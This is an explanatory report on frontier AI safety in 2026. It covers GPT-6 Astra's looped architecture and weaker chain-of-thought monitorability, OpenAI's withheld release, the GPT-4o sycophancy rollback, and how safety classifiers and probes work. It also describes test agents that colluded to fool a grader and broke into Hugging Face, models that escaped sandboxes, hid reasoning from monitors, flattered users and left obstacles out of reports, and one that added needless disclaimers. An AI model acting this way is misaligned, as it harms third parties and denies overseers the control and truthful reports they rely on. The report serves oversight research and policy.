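AI companies have good reason to worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors, and requiring them to work on site with company devices is a reasonable precaution. Secrecy about the findings is harder to defend once a company has fixed the faults. The complaint about time is also strong, but more days would not solve everything. A model that detects a test on the first day will probably still detect it in the third week, so evaluators also need access to its reasoning, internal states and records of real use. In the pilot, two people found faults that OpenAI's staff had missed, which suggests that depth of access can matter more than the number of testers.

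Governments test models too. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that Astra had gone through the usual process with the US government, which asked for no changes. This is weak evidence of safety unless we know what the government tested and what result would have led it to object.

### The release that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with selected customers. Later that month it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI still released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, so the decision appears to have applied to one model rather than to all releases.

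This is the clearest case so far of alignment results stopping a release. OpenAI chose not to sell a more recent model despite fierce competition with Anthropic. The faults might not have stopped earlier releases, since they concerned the model's judgement at work rather than a new ability to cause catastrophe.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. In the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries after finding that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks. It also reports expanding its monitoring for misalignment, strengthening containment for internal training and testing, and restricting access to versions that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Apart from the new refusal boundaries, these changes act on the system around the model. None of them would directly teach a model to stay within its authority, so they do not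 explain how OpenAI dealt with the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

The test results also do not show that those faults had gone. GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes its similar scores harder to trust. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow.

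## Case study: the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's architecture

The most public argument about a frontier model's architecture began in September 2026. Days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a news report claimed that the model used recurrent depth, or looping. OpenAI then admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Researchers disagree about whether looping contributed much to this difficulty, and about whether a small amount of looping is dangerous in itself.

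### From the leak to the system card

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique improving Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The claim came from an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", who identified the technique as recurrent depth, according to Hashim.

Safety experts began voicing alarm the same day. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He had just led Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* quotes him as writing that a lack of chains of thought "would have greatly undermined" that work. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*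 that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

On the social network X, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused but did not deny that Astra used recurrence. In Astra's defence, he said that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

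OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and acknowledged in the system card that monitorability had fallen substantially. Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. Just learning that a monitor was present could make it write less. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, so it suspects the risk is largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

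Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do under instruction but not how often it would try on its own. OpenAI decided to go ahead partly because Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company added that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it did not explain how it might define that limit. Without a definition, outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to the limit or whether a later model has passed it.

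Giving a monitor more of a model's reasoning does not always help it catch violations. In a later simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute, one monitor missed more of Astra's violations when it had the full reasoning text.

### Which claims OpenAI has confirmed

Some coverage treats Astra's looping as an established fact. Kahn writes that OpenAI used it for part of the network, and that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Hashim is more cautious and treats Pachocki's reply as an argument that any recurrence is modest. The public evidence for each claim is uneven:

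| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source in The Information; Pachocki did not deny it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's post; OpenAI referred Hashim back to it when asked for more |
| OpenAI limited the looping to protect readability | Remarks by OpenAI researchers, as Kahn describes them |
| Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's system card |
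| Changes in architecture did not cause the decline | Statements by OpenAI and its researchers |

OpenAI's researchers keep insisting that "architecture changes" were not to blame, which would be strange if there had been none. This makes the leak more believable, but it does not reveal which layers loop, how many times they run, or whether the number of loops can vary. The system card briefly describes Astra's data and training but not its architecture.

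### What a factor of two means

OpenAI's best argument is that looping is just another way to make a model deeper. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author helped write the AI forecast *AI 2027*, puts it this way: if a dangerous plan takes 1,000 layers of computation, an overseer should worry about any model that can do 1,000 layers without writing anything down, whether or not some layers repeat.

Pachocki's factor of two still allows several loops through part of a network. For example, a 60-layer model that ran its middle 20 layers four times would pass through 40 + 80 = 120 layers, double its original depth. But a factor of two is too small for the thousands of latent steps that people usually associate with neuralese.

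Ordinary growth might have produced the same increase. Sheffield and colleagues estimated that depth grows by about 22% a year if training compute grows fivefold. At that rate, depth would have roughly doubled in the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra (1.22^3.5 ≈ 2). Their estimate concerns future growth and rests on open-weight models, so this is only a rough check. Still, it suggests Astra may be no deeper than a conventional successor to GPT-4 would have been by 2026, and nobody would have called that successor a breach of a red line.

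The argument has two gaps. GPT-4's architecture is secret, so outsiders can't convert a multiple of its depth into an absolute figure, as they could with an open-weight model. "Depth" could also mean either the number of layers that each token passes through or the longest unwritten path through the whole text. These differ if loops share a key-value cache, because the unwritten path then lengthens with the text. There is no particular reason to think Astra works this way, but OpenAI could have ruled it out in a fuller statement, and could also have specified whether the factor of two holds at the highest number of loops the model can run.

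### Why a small loop worries people

Kahn reports that several of the critics feared that OpenAI would make looping normal and that other companies would copy and extend it. They did not claim that looping had made Astra's own reasoning unreadable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the amount of recurrence and destroy the readability of the chain of thought. His colleague Greenblatt most fears that such scaling would move all or nearly all of a model's reasoning out of sight, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The summary also repeats The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed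 the technique.

This argument is stronger than it may look because a company can easily extend a loop. Extra loops add no parameters, so a team that has already learned to train looped models could increase the depth in small steps, each of which seems harmless compared with the last. Employees can understand a ban on recurrence and a whistleblower can report a violation, but a rule allowing "a moderate amount of recurrence" would need a numerical limit to be as clear.

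The design also has commercial advantages. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train cheaper models on its output, which American companies have accused Chinese companies of doing.

The claim about computing power needs qualification because each loop uses computation, so a looped model is more expensive to run than the same model without loops. It saves money only if it replaces a larger model that would otherwise be needed for the same performance. Astral Codex Ten argues that this naturally limits looping, because on a fixed budget every extra loop means fewer written tokens, and at some point the tokens are more useful. Repeated layers also add no new knowledge. Pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of human reasoning in words, which helps it reason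 in writing, but the model has no comparable source for learning long reasoning in vectors.

How reassuring this is depends on how well looping works. The blogger asked Anthropic's model Fable to estimate the benefit of doubling a model's depth, and it answered 0.03 of a model generation with loops and about 0.25 with real layers. A language model's guess is weak evidence, and it fits poorly with the results of Saunshi and colleagues, whose looped models nearly matched unlooped ones of the same total depth on synthetic reasoning problems. Loops may add little to a model's knowledge but do much more for its reasoning, which is what unwritten planning requires. The difficulty of training may also be temporary. If a laboratory finds a good way to teach long reasoning in vectors, cost will not deter it for long.

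Pachocki's figure is therefore an answer to the charge that Astra is a neuralese model, but not to the fear about precedent. OpenAI could have addressed that fear by naming a maximum depth for future models and saying what it would do if it reached that limit.

### Did looping cause the decline?

Tomek Korbak, first author on the July 2025 paper on monitorability, now works on alignment at OpenAI. Gizmodo reports that he attributes Astra's decline to greater intelligence, not architecture. Still, he describes himself as deeply worried about losing the chain of thought, for which he thinks there is no good substitute. Pachocki also expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Raschka, the machine learning writer, who has no stake in defending Astra, also doubts that looping explains the decline.

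One part of the decline is that Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.5 Thinking on tests of CoT controllability. A modest increase in depth is unlikely to explain such a large jump, because tasks like avoiding a particular word take very little sequential computation. Changes in RL or the training data are more likely causes. The cause of the drop in incriminating statements is less clear. A deeper model may have less need to write such things down, but Astra may also have learned in training to leave them out.

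Evidence published later mostly supports OpenAI. In its November study of the model lifecycle, the company linked better text prediction to stronger unwritten reasoning. Twelve days later, Pachocki released a history of how well OpenAI's base models predict text. Mowshowitz points out that it shows little progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a very large improvement in 2026. If the lifecycle study is right, models from 2026 should need less written reasoning even if none of them looped.

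A competitor also offers some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without showing it in the chain of thought. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning better than earlier models did, according to IT Home. If two companies see the same change, one company's unusual architecture is a less likely explanation. But Anthropic also keeps its architectures secret, so outsiders can't use Claude as an example of a model without loops.

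Greater capability and architecture overlap as causes, because developers adopt a new architecture to make a model better, and a better model often predicts text better. If looping helped Astra predict text, it would have caused some of the decline that OpenAI attributes to capability. Researchers could test this by training a looped and an unlooped model until they predict text equally well, giving both the same RL, and comparing how easily a monitor can follow them. Any difference would be the effect of looping beyond its effect on general ability. OpenAI has not published such a test. On current evidence, general progress probably explains most of the decline, while the contribution of looping is unknown and may be small.

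### Disclosure, agreements and law

Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with proper technical specifications. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research offered a draft standard in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). The proposal's central request is that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models and let an outside party verify the figures.

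Redwood defines near-frontier broadly, as any general-purpose model inside a company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company may never sell. The definition is this broad because a company can abandon an unreadable architecture fairly easily while it is still a prototype, but much less easily once a product depends on it.

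The verifier would not need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees might be enough, provided they could also tell the verifier privately if the published account was wrong. This would protect trade secrets, but the check would depend on what the employees know and are willing to say.

Redwood also suggests a measure based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. A company would calculate the index twice, once normally and once with the model answering without a chain of thought. Suppose that a gain of 10 points on the normal score has usually come with a gain of 5 on the score without a chain of thought. A new architecture that raised the normal score by 10 and the other by 12 would stand out, because it would be helping unwritten reasoning far more than usual. This comparison could separate the effect of looping from general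 progress better than anything OpenAI has published about Astra.

Finally, each company would publish a policy describing which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would justify using them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much of its research effort goes into such designs. If these rules had existed, OpenAI would have had to explain Astra's design before a leak forced it to address the subject. But the rules require only disclosure, so OpenAI could have followed all of them and still built the same model.

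In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue that everyone may benefit if all developers keep their models readable, but that any one developer could lose customers by doing so alone. They consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements. Which of these is necessary depends on the monitorability tax, the added cost of keeping a model readable. If that cost is almost nothing, social pressure may be enough. If the savings from looping really reach 50% to 90%, a voluntary promise would be very hard to keep, particularly for a company that suspects its competitors of cheating.

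Some of their recommendations make sense however large the tax turns out to be. Developers should publish monitorability tests in their system cards, as OpenAI did for Astra, and governments should prepare ways to verify compliance before they need them. Delaney and colleagues also want outside researchers to work on monitoring future architectures, in case the effort to preserve current ones fails.

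Legislation could bind a developer that declined to join an agreement. Mowshowitz argued during the September dispute that it might be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom, according to Mynet. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) link readability to accountability and argue that greater capability must not come at the expense of the ability to scrutinise AI. *Suspicious Minds* opens with a list of the year's incidents, including an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems and a false tip that Anthropic agents sent to a real police department. An investigator who has only a log of actions from such an incident may be able to establish what an agent did but not why, which makes it harder to decide who should have prevented it. A law requiring readability would still need a workable test for it, and opaque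 serial depth is the closest so far.

### Perplexity as a common limit

In November, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay on OpenAI's website, that developers instead agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

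The essay gives the loss, or log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models on the company's internal code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model reached about 0.76 and began producing important results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% at a loss of 0.91, about 47% at 0.76, and about 50% at 0.70.

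Pachocki prefers this measure because it keeps its meaning as benchmarks go out of date. Tests written for GPT-2 can't distinguish today's models, but loss can still be used to compare all of them. He also thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce many advances in pretraining, too quickly for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. A limit on the result of pretraining would apply however much of the research AI had done.

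He acknowledges several problems with using loss. Companies use different data. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it misses improvements made after pretraining. It also has a floor, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Near it, a small drop in loss might represent a large jump in ability, so a limit that looked cautious could be far too generous.

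Models from different companies are hard to compare even on identical text, because they divide it into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.96. The total loss is 240 in both cases, so they predict the file equally well, although the second appears worse. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has suggested dividing the total by the number of bytes, which removes the discrepancy. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's models, because MAI-2 Base uses the same tokens and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Mowshowitz quotes the MAI-2 Base score as 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol.

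Reuters pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The undefined limit in Astra's system card has the same weakness. Pachocki has described the form of a commitment and at least one way to measure progress towards the limit, but developers don't yet have a number to accept or refuse.

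### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

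He compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. IT Home gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

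Kaplan also thinks a limit could do harm. Developers might manipulate the measure or compensate for weaker pretraining with more RL, where a faulty grader can teach a model to pursue rewards. In recent Anthropic system cards, models with more pretraining had lower scores for misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He warns that evaluation awareness makes these scores harder to interpret, since a larger model may be better at recognising a test.

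The figures are a convincing case against using loss alone to rank models by capability. They are a weaker case against using it to protect monitorability. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and much of o1's gain came from learning to reason at length in writing, where an overseer could read it. Loss does not reflect such gains, but it may still be a reasonable warning of how much a model can do without writing. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 supports this, because neither is a reasoning model and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Kaplan himself accepts that stronger pretraining is linked to more internal reasoning.

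However, loss would be a poor guide to looping, because two models can predict text equally well even if one goes through many more steps without writing them out. Opaque serial depth, which measures the length of that unwritten computation, would distinguish them, but it would miss a model of ordinary depth that had learned to do more in each pass. A limit intended to keep reasoning readable would probably have to include both loss and opaque serial depth.

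Kaplan would rather combine several checks: benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the company. He also suggests a delay before a company uses a new frontier model internally to build its successor. He is more hopeful about monitoring than Astra's critics are. He thinks developers can still catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen their monitors in proportion to their models. Unlike plans the model has not yet acted on, these acts leave traces outside its reasoning, so a capable monitor might detect them even if the model wrote very little down.

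## Observation in use: what deployed models showed

Kaplan's point that misconduct leaves traces applies to models in use, whether by customers or only by the company's own staff. A developer that finds such traces can change the training, the release tests or the software around the model. It can also withdraw the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

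### The update that users liked too much

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April to ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behaviour largely to the rewards used in training. In reinforcement learning, several signals score each answer, and their relative weights shape what the model learns. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something was wrong with the answer, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

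A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen:

reward = (1 − w) × p + w × u

Here *p* is the primary score, *u* is the user-feedback score and *w* is the weight on user feedback. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer has the higher combined score at a weight of 0.2 (0.74 to 0.66), but the lower one at 0.4 (0.68 to 0.72). With the same two signals, training favours the flattering answer once the weight exceeds one-third.

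OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. To measure how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, it would have had to train the same update without them and compare the two.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the reward, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, preferences and usage. But a model trained to please people will probably do well in a test of whether it pleases them. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway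 because the numbers looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Both fixes were fast because neither required training.

The slower changes affected the release process. Until then, OpenAI had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and a poor result did not directly block a launch. It now committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgement and users seemed happy. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback. OpenAI had also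 promised in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to refine its core training techniques. When it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over the model's conduct at work, it did what the 2025 commitment called for, though by then it had stronger reasons to be careful.

### From the Hugging Face breach back to training

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an OpenAI test of hacking ability, not in a product. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its customers get to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents reached the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.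 OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July.

Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat. A model can evidently know a rule and still break it, so teaching these models the rule again would probably not have helped much.

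The two investigations reached somewhat different conclusions about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because a developer can stop the theft of answers by storing them more securely, but a model that is trying to fool a grader will look for another way.

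OpenAI then looked for the origins of this behaviour in training. In one RL exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In the training runs that led to the incident, cheating became more common over time, and in one of those runs, probing of computer systems outside the task also increased. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this taught some of them to look for other agents even when the tool was switched off.

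Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking evaluation, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join these discussions. Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI can't simply train it away.

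Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July they found that agents had compromised an internal service. They took the service offline, repaired it and let the evaluations resume two days later. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signs.

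Its remedies reach further back into training than the GPT-4o repairs did:

- In pretraining, OpenAI is adding material on how agents should behave, including the risks of unauthorised access, and filtering out model-generated text that could reinforce bad conduct.
- In RL, it is using reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour across more tasks. It is also setting thresholds for when misconduct requires immediate containment, a correction during the run, or a correction before the next one.
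- Around the model, it requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work and is extending chain-of-thought monitoring, with the aim of covering every model that has access to tools.

None of these remedies changes the architecture, although the monitoring still relies on readable reasoning.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could also reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what the incident looked like, so its monitoring may still miss misconduct that differs from last summer's.

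### Which pauses have ended

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI stopped again in September. Most of that work has since restarted.

| What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL training on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale work resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Restarted on 28 August; some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
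| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August under new rules |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Most RL had resumed by 31 August, after several weeks, but some environments had not |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |

OpenAI said the first pause came at great cost. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the delay to research, which was a larger but less visible loss.

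OpenAI used the September pause to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that its test agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and that some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults before restarting training. It also said it had found no easy route to the internet that would have let agents hide their activity from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training resumed without internet access. The test agents' success is a good reason to have run the tests, and it suggests that the isolation OpenAI had relied on until then was inadequate.

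### How Anthropic repaired its training tasks

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during RL. The model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments that encouraged them.

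By the spring, Anthropic was producing new RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, for faults that ranged from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. Each flagged environment needed repairs and a new certificate before it could enter another run, which constrained training. Some faulty environments still stayed in use, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

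On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner's environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told it had none. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments and built a classifier to detect escape attempts. It had already built one for evaluations, which blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For RL, it modified the design so that training would not reward the model for evading the classifier. At the end of August, some environments were still paused pending manual review, and others pending an improved classifier.

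A later assessment by Anthropic suggests that newer models behave better. In a simulation based on the worst of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks updated RL and alignment environments explain much of the improvement, and it found that adding alignment environments reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. As with other cases of evaluation awareness, this makes it hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

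### Text classifiers and activation probes

Retraining takes time, so companies also add safeguards that act while a model runs. Two common kinds are text classifiers and activation probes. A text classifier is a separate model that reads requests, answers or both. A probe uses the hidden states that the main model has already computed. In its simplest form it calculates

score = σ(w · h + b)

where *h* is the hidden state at one token, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, developers run harmful and harmless examples through the model, record its hidden states and find the weights that best separate the two groups.

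Probes take far less computation than text classifiers. With a hidden size of 8,192, a simple probe takes about 16,000 operations per token, while a text classifier with 1 billion parameters takes about 2 billion, or roughly 120,000 times as many. If the main model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the classifier adds about 1% to the computation and the probe adds almost nothing.

OpenAI's monitoring overhead is still roughly 20%, because its activation classifiers pass suspicious cases to larger systems for investigation. In a hypothetical system where an investigation takes five times as much computation as the original task, investigating 4% of tasks would add 20% overhead, and investigating 1% would add 5%. The overhead therefore depends much more on how often the classifiers flag a task than on how much computation they use.

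The two kinds also differ in how quickly they respond. A probe can produce a score as the model generates each token. A text classifier can also run alongside the model, but if it waits for the complete answer, the user has to wait too. For an agent, timing matters most just before it acts. Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations has to decide before the software carries out a command, so any delay in the classifier also delays the agent. OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for an alert from its monitoring of research, which is fast enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days but too slow to prevent a single destructive command.

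Wrongful refusals are difficult to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will catch 95 harmful requests and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms will be false. A second, more thorough check can remove most of these false alarms, which is a good reason to start with a probe that takes little compute and follow it with a larger classifier.

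OpenAI warned customers that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through OpenAI's API, the task stops, which could be a serious nuisance in an automated system.

| | Text classifier | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | A separate forward pass over the text | A small calculation on existing hidden states |
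| Delay | Depends on the classifier's size and how much text it needs | Very short |
| Wrongful refusals | A large classifier can consider more context | A simple probe may confuse a dangerous topic with a dangerous request |
| A new main model | The classifier can often stay | Developers need to train a new probe |

The probes in the last row are unusually tied to architecture because the weights in *w* apply to the hidden states of one particular model. If the next model has a hidden size of 10,240 instead of 8,192, the old probe will not fit. If the size stays the same, a new training run will probably arrange information differently. Further post-training could also shift the hidden states, so developers have to check a probe again even when the architecture has not changed.

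Some architectures take more work to monitor than others. In a looped transformer, the same layer produces a different hidden state on each pass, so developers must decide which passes to monitor. With latent reasoning, they could still attach a probe to the vectors, but the larger systems that investigate the probe's alarms would have much less text to read. A company that relies on probes therefore has a practical, though not overwhelming, reason to prefer familiar architectures. If it switches, it can reuse its labelled examples, and training a simple probe takes little compute. Testing the new probe against determined attackers is likely to take longer than training it.

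### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. Anthropic described the earlier pair's safeguards in August. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that check its inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. Selected partners can use Mythos 5, which runs without the cybersecurity safeguards.

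This arrangement suits knowledge that is useful to both attackers and defenders. If Anthropic removed it from the model, security teams would lose it too. Training two models would cost more, and modules that can switch a subject on or off inside the network are still only a research design. Anthropic can serve both groups from one training run by changing only the surrounding system. It can also strengthen a classifier after release without retraining the model, which could make it worse at something else.

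Some evidence suggests that the outer safeguards work. Anthropic tested its safeguards on transcripts of the three incidents it initially disclosed. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. The outer safeguards are a sensible place to put the main defence against misuse, where the danger usually comes from a customer's request.

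However good it is, a safeguard outside the model protects only the places where the company has switched it on. The three incidents happened because evaluators needed to measure the model without it. Sometimes the gap is less deliberate or harder to justify. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026.

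A model's own account of what it is doing can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that new monitors that review chains of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. Its live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. This supports both using several different safeguards and making the model itself less reckless. OpenAI similarly says that its monitoring for Astra cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable, and it hopes that future models will never trigger the monitoring.

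The two levels are therefore easier to defend as a way to control who can use a dangerous skill than as a response to misalignment. An agent that misbehaves during RL or an internal evaluation may never encounter the classifiers that protect the public product. OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training address this gap by requiring evidence before a run continues.

### What incident reports leave out

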